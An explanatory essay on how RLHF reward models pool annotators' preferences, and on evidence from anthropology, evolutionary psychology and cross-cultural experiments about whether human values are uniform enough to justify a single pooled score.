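# How psychologically uniform humans are, and what pooled preference data can tell a reward model

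## Pooled preference data and the question of human uniformity

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human choices. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer merges many thousands of these choices into one scoring function, the reward model, which guides the system's further training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of its appeal is that it needs no theory of what people value, but in its usual form it assumes that people's choices differ mainly by chance, so that one score can stand for all of them. Whether this assumption holds depends partly on how alike human minds and values are, and partly on what merging does to choices that conflict.

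### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. Next they collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of what changes is the style of the answers. Lambert gave two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had learned only to continue text, named George W. Bush and then wandered off to governors, gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

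RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models to imitate sample answers, and they use automatic checks as the reward wherever a program can verify the result, as in much of mathematics. According to Lambert, this leaves preference data to cover style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". People are probably least likely to agree on these matters.

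In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells the user to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single quick run-through and tells the user to rest. An annotator, someone the developer pays or invites to judge responses, reads both and picks one. The record of that choice, called a preference comparison, contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. In pooled data, the developer merges comparisons from many annotators and ignores who made which choice.

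To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here u(a) is the utility of response a, a number for how good it is. Only the difference between the two utilities matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%; if a is ahead by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points about 88%. Nobody observes u, so the developer puts a neural network r in its place and adjusts the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a penalty of

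log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices the same.

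The formula contains one u and no symbol for the annotator, so anyone who fits it to pooled data assumes that everybody has the same utility function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption as "no annotator effects", alongside the assumptions that preferences are transitive and that a single number can capture them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer technique, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO and its main variants keep the single-reward assumption.

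The assumption has some basis, since people do choose carelessly, and the same person may choose differently on a different day. Halpern and colleagues grant that the approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But noise and disagreement can produce the same data. Suppose annotators pick the warm reply to the panicking user 70% of the time. They might all find it slightly better, by 0.85 points, and choose inconsistently, or seven in ten might always want warmth and three in ten always want briskness. The pooled count and the fitted score are the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, no finite set of pairwise choices is enough to recover the mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

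Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences a choice but does not reach the reward model hidden context, the most obvious example being the annotator's identity. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions by asking its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This hurts the students who need the grant much more than it helps the majority, even though no annotator made a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that in such cases the fitted reward model ranks options by Borda count, an old voting rule.

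The last training step can make the outcome starker than the votes were. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained system gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β × r)

where β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Take the 70–30 split again, and suppose that the original model produced the two replies equally often and produced no others. With β = 1 the trained system gives the warm reply 70% of the time, which mirrors the annotators. With β = 5 it gives the warm reply almost 99% of the time. The three in ten who wanted the brisk one have practically disappeared from the system's behavior, though they were hardly a fringe in the data.

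Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model must generalize: to responses no one has compared, to prompts no one has tried, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. More comparisons and better networks may help with the first two. Generalizing to new people depends partly on how alike people are, which anthropologists and psychologists were debating long before reward models existed.

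### Psychic unity and its rival

Psychic unity is the thesis that all human populations share the same basic mental makeup. *Psychic unity of mankind*, a Lancaster University glossary entry, traces the idea to the ancient Greeks and its anthropological form to Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), the founding figure of German anthropology, from whom Franz Boas adopted it. According to the entry, anthropologists today generally accept the doctrine but no longer build much theory on it.

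The rival view holds that culture forms the mind. Shweder and Sullivan (1993), in *Cultural Psychology*, describe their field as the comparative study of how culture and psyche "make each other up", and they set out to reassess psychic unity. Two years earlier Shweder had written that cultural traditions produce not so much unity as "ethnic divergences in mind, self, and emotion", a formulation that students still read in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Introduction to Cultural Psychology*. Shweder and Sullivan propose that people begin with a large common stock of possible meanings and distinctions, and that each culture keeps some of it in use and lets the rest go dormant, so two adults may differ deeply even though they started out much the same. They give speech sounds as an example. Infants can hear distinctions that their own language does not use, such as one between two "t" sounds in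 Hindi, and most lose the ability by the end of their first year if they hear only one language.

Cultural psychology still accepts that some things are universal. Shweder and Sullivan's slogan is "universalism without the uniformity", and Shweder (2011), in *The Three Psychologies*, says that the field presupposes many universals, among them the capacity to want things and to value them as good or bad. The disagreement is more about which part of the mind deserves attention. Shweder retells, with some admitted license, an anthropologist's objection to the experiments that the psychologists Michael Cole and John Gay ran among the Kpelle people of Liberia. The anthropologist argued that the Kpelle think just as everyone else does and differ only in their beliefs, values and classifications.

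That may be an adequate defense of psychic unity, but it allows for variation in nearly everything that matters for a reward model, because annotators draw on their beliefs, values and classifications when they choose between two replies. Pooling requires people not only to share mental machinery but also to mostly reach the same judgment when they apply it to the same case. Even perfectly uniform minds would not guarantee this agreement. If everyone favored their own group, for example, the tendency would be universal but the resulting preferences would conflict.

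### What "universal" can mean

Much of the argument over psychological universals is vague because people use "universal" for claims of very different strength. In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a scale of universality based on whether a psychological process exists in every culture, whether people everywhere use it for the same purpose, and whether they use it equally readily.

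- A **nonuniversal** is missing from some cultures altogether. Calculating on an imagined abacus is an example: people without the tool do not have the skill.
- An **existential universal** exists everywhere, but people put it to different uses. Success and failure can both spur anyone to try harder, yet in one culture success may be the main spur and in another failure.
- A **functional universal** exists everywhere and serves the same purpose, though people resort to it more in some places than in others. Paying a price to punish someone who has behaved unfairly is the usual illustration.
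- An **accessibility universal** exists everywhere, serves the same purpose and comes equally readily to everyone. A rough sense of quantity, which even infants have, is a candidate.

The claim that "all humans care about fairness" could hold at any of the last three levels. If it holds only at the functional level, one population may give up a large gain to punish a cheat while another hardly bothers. A single pooled score for fair and unfair outcomes would suit both populations only if the claim held close to the accessibility level. Norenzayan and Heine's scale also compares cultures, while annotators are individuals. Two people who grew up on the same street can weigh fairness differently, and comparing cultures won't reveal that difference.

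### Three readings of a pooled score

Suppose a reward model scores the warm reply above the brisk one. The score could reflect a **shared core** of value judgements that nearly all people make in the same direction and with similar priority. It could reflect a **shared structure with different weights**, where people recognize the same values but rank them differently. Or it could be an **averaged artifact**, a ranking produced by merging conflicting rankings that few or none of the contributors hold themselves.

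If ten people rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 10 and all say 5, the mean is 5. The mean is also 5 if five people say 0 and five say 10, even though every rating is then five points away from it. Pairwise comparisons can hide the same kind of disagreement. If ten people are indifferent between two replies and pick at random, the expected split is even. The split is also even if five people always pick one reply and five always pick the other. Bradley–Terry gives the two replies equal scores in both cases.

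Different weights are harder to spot, since people who differ only in this way will agree on many questions. Suppose everyone rates the warm reply 8 for kindness and 4 for candor, and the brisk reply 4 and 8. Someone who gives kindness 70% of the weight scores the warm reply 6.8 and the brisk one 5.2. Someone who gives candor 70% reverses those scores. If we average the two people, the replies tie at 6, though neither person rates them equally. So averaging can misrepresent people who share the same values if their weights differ enough to flip the choice. This is still a separate case from people having different values, because the remedy is different. A developer who knows that people share the values can ask each user how they weigh them, but if people don't recognize the same values, there is no common scale on which to ask.

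No single kind of evidence can decide among these readings. Evolutionary theory can give reason to expect the same psychological machinery in every population, and ethnographers can check whether a practice or moral rule turns up wherever they look. Such evidence helps in judging whether a shared core is plausible, but it helps little in determining which values take priority, because a society may praise both generosity and honesty without settling which matters more when they conflict. Experimenters who repeat one task in many societies can get closer to an answer and place a process on Norenzayan and Heine's scale, provided that their subjects do not all come from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), as most subjects in psychology have.

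Value surveys can show the spread of answers, which a mean conceals. Researchers can use them to calculate the between-country share, the fraction of variation among individuals that is due to differences between country averages. A low share would mean that nationality predicts little about a person's values, but this could be true either because people everywhere agree or because they disagree as much with their compatriots as with foreigners. Moral questionnaires address the weights more directly, since respondents report how much they care about harm, loyalty or authority. Comparing answers across groups requires measurement invariance, which means that each item relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Without it, groups may score differently only because they read the questions differently.

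For any assumed mix of preferences, researchers can calculate which ranking the fitted model will produce and how many contributors would share it, but the calculation doesn't establish what people actually prefer. The most direct evidence comes from records of annotators' choices and tests of trained reward models. If a developer has recorded who chose what, researchers can compare the pooled ranking with the individual ones. High agreement can still mislead, because it depends on which responses annotators were given to compare. Agreement on pairs where one response is obviously bad doesn't show that annotators would agree on closer pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a model coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

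## The evolutionary argument for a common psychology, and the ethnographic record

The main theoretical argument for psychic unity comes from evolutionary biology. It has to explain why people would share a psychology when no two of them, apart from identical twins, have the same genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that sexual reproduction, which makes individuals genetically unique, also keeps the complicated parts of their minds alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, gave a shorter version in a blog post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008).

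### Why complex machinery should be species-wide

The argument concerns complex adaptations, which are systems of many interdependent parts, such as the eye, that natural selection built up because they helped organisms reproduce. It has five steps.

1. Many mental abilities are complex adaptations. Handling objects feels effortless, but AI researchers discovered how much machinery it takes when they tried to program a computer to move half a dozen blocks around.
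2. A complex adaptation needs many genes. Tooby and Cosmides put the number in the thousands for the female reproductive system.
3. Selection assembles these genes one at a time. A gene that works only in combination with others brings little benefit until most of the population carries the others.
4. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complex design that relied on uncommon genes would come apart in its owner's children.
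5. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if practically everyone carries the genes for it.

Yudkowsky imagines a mechanism that needs six genes, each present in one person in ten. Only one person in a million would have all six, so the genes would rarely benefit their carriers. Tooby and Cosmides use the two sexes to show the effect of reshuffling genes. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs, their children would have neither set of organs complete, because a child receives a random half of each parent's genes. In fact, both sexes carry nearly all the instructions for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. In alligators, the switch is the temperature of the nest. So one species can contain two very different designs if all its members carry the genes for both.

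Yudkowsky words the third step too strongly. He writes that a gene must become "nearly universal" before selection noticeably favors a second gene that depends on it. A commenter on the post objected that the second gene can spread when only 20% of the population has the first, as long as the second does no harm on its own. The commenter is right about a pair of genes. If the second gene gives a 5% advantage alongside the first and none without it, its average advantage is still 1%, which is enough for selection to favor it. But the objection weakens as the number of required genes grows. If a gene needs five others, and each is present in 20% of people, only about one person in 3,000 has all five. If each is present in 90%, 59% of people have all five. So "nearly universal" is a fair description of what a long chain of dependent genes requires, but not a short one.

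The reshuffling step may not hold for genes that sit close together on a chromosome, since they tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides grant that a few cooperating genes may stay linked for a while, but they know of no case in humans where anything like a hundred have done so.

The first step is harder to defend for values than for vision, which plainly needs specialized machinery. People might acquire a preference for candor over kindness through some general ability to learn, in which case the argument establishes only that they share that ability.

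### What can still vary

Even where the argument holds, it implies only that people share a mechanism's basic design, and its settings can still differ from person to person. Everybody has a stomach, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind. They suppose that all humans have a mechanism that regulates aggression, but some people inherit a "shorter fuse". They compare the effect of ordinary genetic diversity to 10,000 microscopic lesions placed at random in otherwise identical brains.

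Another of Yudkowsky's commenters made this point using pity as the example. If the capacity for pity is a complex adaptation, nearly everyone has it, but this doesn't tell us how much pity a given person will feel in a given situation. The amount could be anything from slight to overwhelming, and in some psychopaths it may be zero. The commenter concluded that psychic unity is an empty claim. That goes too far, because it is informative that people everywhere feel pity at all, when a mind built differently might not. For a reward model, though, the amount matters more, because two annotators who both feel pity for the panicking user, one a little and the other a lot, may choose different replies.

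Tooby and Cosmides also argue that selection makes a trait more uniform the more it affects survival and reproduction. People therefore differ more in their taste in hats, or their beliefs about gods, than in their wish to keep breathing. By this reasoning, annotators should agree that a chatbot must not help poison someone, but there is much less reason to expect them to agree on how long, warm or blunt an answer should be.

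Selection can also preserve differences when a trait is more advantageous the rarer it is. The standard example is a contest between hawks, which fight over every prize, and doves, which retreat from hawks and share with each other. A lone hawk among doves wins every prize, but as hawks become more common, they fight each other more often and get hurt. If a prize raises fitness by V and an injury reduces it by C, with C larger than V, the two strategies do equally well when the fraction of hawks is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, that fraction is 20%.

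A population can reach this balance in two ways. One animal in five may be a hawk for life, or every animal may behave as a hawk one time in five. An observer who only counted fights could not tell the difference, just as pooled choices cannot separate stable disagreement from noise. In humans, Tooby and Cosmides expect most alternative strategies to come from mechanisms that everyone has and that respond to circumstances, since a person who can adapt to the situation will usually do better than one committed to a strategy at conception. They don't rule out genetic switches. But to show that introverts and extraverts, say, are rival strategies, a researcher would have to establish that each type's traits work together in a useful way, that each type does worse as it becomes more common, and that the predicted proportions match the real ones. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that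 had been shown to meet all three conditions.

### The case for recent selection

Two years after Yudkowsky's post, Kaj Sotala made the opposing case to much the same readers in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a summary of Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending concede that the 50,000 or so years since humans spread out of Africa are probably too few for new complex adaptations, but they argue that minor changes can spread quickly and have large effects. Their clearest human example is the ability of adults to digest milk. Skeletons from central and northern Europe that are 7,000 to 8,000 years old show no trace of the gene. About 25% of central Europeans had it 3,000 years ago, and about 80% of people in the two regions have it today. Their behavioral example comes from animals, wild foxes that a Russian scientist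 turned into friendly ones in only forty years of selective breeding.

Tooby and Cosmides report that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between nations or tribes of the same "race", and 7% between "races". Defenders of human unity often cite this statistic. Cochran and Harpending also reply to it, pointing out that around 70% of genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, yet breeds differ obviously in size and temperament. Many small genetic differences can add up to a large difference in a trait if they mostly push in the same direction.

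This is a sound objection to the inference from the 85% figure, but it isn't evidence that human populations differ psychologically. Dog breeders selected hard for particular traits, and somebody would have to show that human environments did something similar. The book offers much less support for that claim. The well-documented human cases concern digestion, skin color and resistance to disease. Cochran and Harpending point to recent variants of genes involved in brain development, but they mostly infer the psychological effects from the conditions people lived in. For example, they suggest that early states made their populations more submissive by killing people who defied them. One of Sotala's commenters noted that rulers, who were presumably not submissive, left more descendants than anyone else. A story about selection is weak evidence when it can so easily be told in either direction.

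The two sides disagree less than the titles of the posts suggest. Tooby and Cosmides had already accepted the milk example, and thought it unlikely that the best threshold for anger was exactly the same everywhere. The sides disagree about how far the settings of mental organs have diverged between populations, but neither believes that some populations have organs that others lack.

### Heritable values

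Twin studies bear on differences between individuals. Researchers compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. A simple estimate of heritability, the fraction of variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

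Twin studies commonly find that social attitudes and values are moderately heritable. If identical twins' scores on some value correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, for example, the estimated heritability is 40%. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) predicts moderate heritability for each of several types of moral value. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) lists a related prediction, that the types have distinct genetic bases, among those that earlier research has supported.

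Values can be heritable even if human nature is universal, because heritability measures only how much genetic differences contribute to the variation in a trait. Genes determine the number of legs a person is born with, but its heritability is about zero because almost everyone is born with two. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a heritable trait is usually a variable setting on a mechanism that everyone has. They also describe "reactive heritability". Suppose everyone's mind follows the rule of being aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. People who inherit strong bodies will then be more aggressive, so aggressiveness will look heritable even though everyone follows the same rule.

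Either explanation is compatible with psychic unity, but both are a problem for pooling preference data. If part of the difference between two annotators is heritable, it is probably fairly stable, so modeling it as random error is a mistake.

### From shared machinery to shared values

Even without genetic differences, the same psychological mechanism can produce different values in different places. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology from the manifest psychology it produces in a particular environment. They contrast a child born in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon, who can expect violent conflict for most of their life, with one born in a !Kung San band in southern Africa, who can expect relative peace. Both children may use the same mechanism to judge from early experience how violent their world is, and if it works, they will grow up with different attitudes to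 violence. Tooby and Cosmides think some of these early adjustments may be irreversible.

Ethnographers have recorded different attitudes in different societies. In texts that Alfano and colleagues collected, one ethnographer reports that the !Kung San attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another names physical bravery as the chief virtue of the Mapuche of South America. Such contrasts are compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's theory, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes to infer common values from common psychological mechanisms without looking at what people have learned.

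In his post, Yudkowsky concludes that we are all "very nearly clones", but he is comparing humans with the whole range of possible minds, and warning readers against imagining that an AI would have human emotions. A reward model has to work on the human scale, where, as one of the first commenters remarked, people who are almost identical by that comparison can still differ enormously.

Convergence matters more in Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree, rather than on what people currently say they want. The AI would have little to act on unless a substantial part of these wishes converged, though Yudkowsky does not assume that people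 agree now or would ever agree about everything.

The complex-adaptation argument gives this hope some support. If two people have the same psychological machinery and disagree only because one of them is misinformed, correcting the mistake should lead them to agree. But the argument doesn't guarantee that most disagreements are of this kind. More knowledge would not obviously equalize two people's thresholds for pity or anger, or undo the effects of a violent childhood on one of them. It would not remove conflicts of interest either, and another commenter on the 2008 post observed that these may leave little overlap between people's desires.

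Coherent extrapolated volition at least requires the AI to hold back where people's improved wishes conflict, but an ordinary reward model has no such provision.

### Brown's universals and the seven cooperative behaviors

Anthropologists have long collected evidence on which values, if any, appear in every society. The best-known list of universals, in Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991), includes telling stories, making promises, marriage and sexual jealousy, along with moral notions such as reciprocity, generosity, hospitality and property. Yudkowsky relies on the list, and says that anthropologists find these things so unremarkable that they hardly bother to report them. Curry and colleagues point out that Brown's book provides no data for these claims, and they treat the entries as hypotheses. The entries are also very broad. Even if every society has some form of marriage, societies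 can disagree about who may marry whom, how many spouses are allowed and whether spouses may leave.

Curry and colleagues tested a shorter list. In their theory, morality-as-cooperation, moral rules solve recurring problems in which people can gain by working together or by settling conflicts with little harm. They used game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven types of solution: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. They predicted that people in every society would regard all seven as morally good.

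Curry and colleagues used 60 societies that earlier researchers had chosen by stratified random sampling from six regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of ethnography, and at least one professional ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language. The team gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Two members read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the readers initially agreed at 0.58 overall but only at 0.14 on fairness, mainly because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind as fairness. The readers then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

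Of the 962 moral judgments in the final count, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom open theft could win admiration as a display of dominance. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

This is good evidence against the strongest forms of moral relativism. If some societies regularly despised loyalty to kin or the repayment of favors, the readers should have come across it. But the researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society across the 60 societies, and they found fairness in only nine. Thin records explain some of the gaps, since societies with more text tended to show more of the values. The standard for a positive judgment was lenient, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough.

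Alfano and colleagues extended the survey by computer. They listed words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "equal share" for fairness, and counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. Differences between world regions were small, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation among paragraphs for any value. To estimate how many societies hold each value, they fitted statistical models that predicted the earlier human readers' judgments from the word counts.

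| Behavior | Positive judgments in 60 societies (Curry and colleagues) | Share of 60 societies, human readers | Share of 256 societies, machine estimate (Alfano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 72% | 74% |
| Bravery (machine estimate also includes generosity) | 101 | 53% | 81% |
| Deference to superiors | 133 | 58% | 84% |
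| Fair division | 17 | 15% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 218 | 90% | 78% |

The machine estimates are rough. Among the paragraphs that people had already coded, the family model flagged 579 as expressing family values, and the human readers agreed on only 110 of them. Across the seven values, agreement between machine and readers ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 on the scale above. The models found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, nearly four times the human figure. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overcounting but argue that the models probably overcount to the same degree in the other 196 societies, where word frequencies are similar, so the true figures there are probably close to those in the original 60. This argument is plausible but indirect, and the two studies share an archive, an author and a theory. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15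 cultures, warns that research on coded ethnographies suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and dated coding schemes.

### Praise without ranking

A more basic limitation for pooled preference data is that both studies record whether people approve of a behavior but not what they would give up for it. Curry and colleagues could code only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or how they resolved conflicts between values, either within a society or between societies. Their impression from the texts was that societies ranked the values differently. Family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others the wish to preserve solidarity prevailed. The value surveys they review also found that several values were close to universal but differed in priority. Word counts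 don't show priorities either. Alfano and colleagues warn against comparing the frequencies of different values in the same society, because the dictionaries differ in size and in how common their words are.

Alfano and colleagues found apparent exceptions in reports that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal as a mark of self-reliance, that Bedouin take pride in carrying off an enemy's cattle, and that Greek villagers admire an animal thief who gets away with it. They interpret these cases as competition between values, with courage or resourcefulness outweighing property. If they are right, the seven values are still universal, but people who share them can weight them differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same act.

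This style of explanation also makes the theory hard to refute. Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn a cooperative behavior only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, and an ingenious defender can usually find one. In a comment published with their article, the psychologist Paul Bloom said he was unsure what would falsify the theory. He also argued that morality covers matters other than cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead, so a list of seven cooperative behaviors may miss some of the matters on which people differ most.

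Ethnographic records, like pooled data, also hide disagreement within a group. An ethnographer who writes that the Zulu ideal is obedience and respect for elders has summarized many people in one sentence and left out any who disagreed. Where individuals' views survive, they often differ. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, cites a case from the Confucian tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and justice, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness and not his father when the two conflict.

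Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the article, describe an experiment on fairness in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The players then judged whether to split the earnings equally or in proportion to work. Those who had worked more thought the proportional split fairer, and those who had worked less thought the equal split fairer. An ethnographer could truthfully record that all of them valued fairness, but if they had been annotators comparing two replies about how to divide the money, the two groups would probably have preferred different replies.

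## Experiments repeated across societies

Experimenters can give people in many societies the same task, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to pass on, and compare how strongly they hold a value such as generosity. Curry and colleagues could not make this comparison from old texts, in which an ethnographer might report only that people in a village praise generosity.

Psychologists have mostly studied people in their own societies, though. According to *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

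### The WEIRD review

Henrich and colleagues wanted to know whether such subjects can represent humanity. They looked for experiments run in many societies. Where they found none, they used meta-analyses and groups of studies that each compared two or three populations. They arranged the evidence in four comparisons, each narrower than the last.

| Comparison | One of the differences | Similarities |
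|---|---|---|
| Industrialized and small-scale societies | Dutch speakers matched arrows by left and right, speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal by north and south | People recognize the basic facial expressions of emotion |
| Western and non-Western societies | Westerners were less inclined to go along with a majority that was plainly wrong | In all 37 populations studied, men cared more than women about a partner's looks |
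| Americans and other Westerners | Among people from six Western countries, only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavors to a choice of 10 | Henrich and colleagues found no research program that had looked for any |
| Typical American subjects and other Americans | College-educated Americans reasoned about morality almost entirely in terms of rights, justice and harm, while others also appealed to community and the sacred | Students and other adults gave similar results for about half of the phenomena in a survey of more than 7,000 studies |

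In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Researchers in the 1960s tested it in 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with square corners. The result comes from a single project and doesn't bear directly on values, but Henrich and colleagues use it to argue that nobody can tell in advance which parts of psychology are universal.

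"The Weirdest People in the World?" mainly argues that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are frequent outliers, and so perhaps the worst population from which to generalize. The paper also accepts that people everywhere probably share a great deal, and some of its figures support this. In studies of facial expressions, for instance, a general ability to recognize emotions accounted for 58% of the variance and cultural differences for 9%.

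Some society has to come last on any measure, so a single extreme result would mean little. Henrich and colleagues rely on finding Westerners at the end of the range repeatedly. But they link several of these findings, including those on choice, conformity and styles of reasoning, to the same individualistic view of the self, so they may partly be counting one difference several times. The literature is also biased toward reporting differences. Henrich and colleagues suspect that few researchers would bother to establish that Americans resemble other Westerners. A review of it therefore can't show how common differences are, only that they exist.

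They also left out personal values and personality traits, because researchers already expected those to vary. Of the experiments they cover, those on fairness, punishment and moral judgment are the closest to what annotators do.

### Sharing money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives real money to one of two anonymous players, the proposer, who offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share. If not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. But subjects in industrialized countries, most of them students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%.

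This pattern seemed so reliable that in 2000 the theorists Nowak, Page and Sigmund published an evolutionary model to explain it. The model matched the students' behavior only when players knew how their partners had treated others. The theorists concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness suited to a world where reputations matter.

Henrich and other researchers then took the game to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and accepted them, much as in the theorists' model before they added reputations. Henrich and colleagues remark that Tsimane theorists, from the Bolivian Amazon, would have seen no need to add reputations if they had known only Tsimane results.

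In the second round of this project, the researchers compared 15 populations, including a sample of American adults. They also ran the dictator game, in which the second player can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer. The Americans gave the most on average, nearly twice as much as the Tsimane or the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. In the ultimatum game, they offered the second most, after the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea.

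To measure how willing people were to punish unfairness, the researchers calculated which offer would earn a proposer the most money, given how often responders refused each amount. If responders accept an offer of 10% only three times in ten but always accept an even split, a proposer earns more by offering half (50% of the money) than by offering 10% (90% × 0.3 = 27% on average). Among the Americans and the Sursurunga, the most profitable offer was five times as high as in 70% of the other societies.

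People made higher offers in societies that depended more on markets and in those that took part in a world religion. These two factors accounted for much of the variation between populations. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the games measure norms for dealing with money and strangers, which developed along with trade and large settlements. In almost half of the societies, people were also more likely to refuse an offer the further it rose above an even split. Experimenters had not seen this among undergraduates and had not expected it.

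Students do not represent even their own country well. In dictator games, adults in Missouri gave an average of 47% of the money, and college freshmen gave 32%. If the Hadza and the Tsimane gave around 25%, a little over half as much as adults like these, the freshmen were closer to them than to the Missourians. So American students may be the most extreme group on some measures, but they are not the most extreme on generosity.

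Another experiment compared students in a range of industrialized societies. Players could put money into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so a contribution helped the group but cost the contributor money. Players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and social background, people everywhere were about equally willing to punish those who gave little. But the populations differed sharply in how much they punished people who had given more than the punisher, which many players did in about half of the samples. This canceled out the boost to cooperation that punishment had produced among students in Zurich.

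Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept the complaint about narrow samples but doubt that economic games reveal deep differences in moral psychology. In real life, nobody hands out free money to share with a complete stranger, so players have to guess whose money it is and what the other person is owed. The Lamalera, who hunt together and made very generous offers, may see the money as joint property, while the Tsimane and the Machiguenga, who farm on their own and offered very little, may see it as theirs to keep. All three groups could have the same sense of fairness but understand the situation differently. Baumard and Sperber propose giving each group the same detailed story about where the money came from and how the players are related, to find out whether they weigh the same facts in the same way.

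Their explanation fits the link with markets about as well as a difference in values does, since people who trade with strangers every day would bring different assumptions to the game. We can't tell which is right without the proposed test. A developer of reward models would want to know, because stating the circumstances in a prompt should bring annotators closer together if they disagree because they imagine different ones, but it won't help if they imagine the same circumstances and weigh them differently.

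### Accidents and intentions

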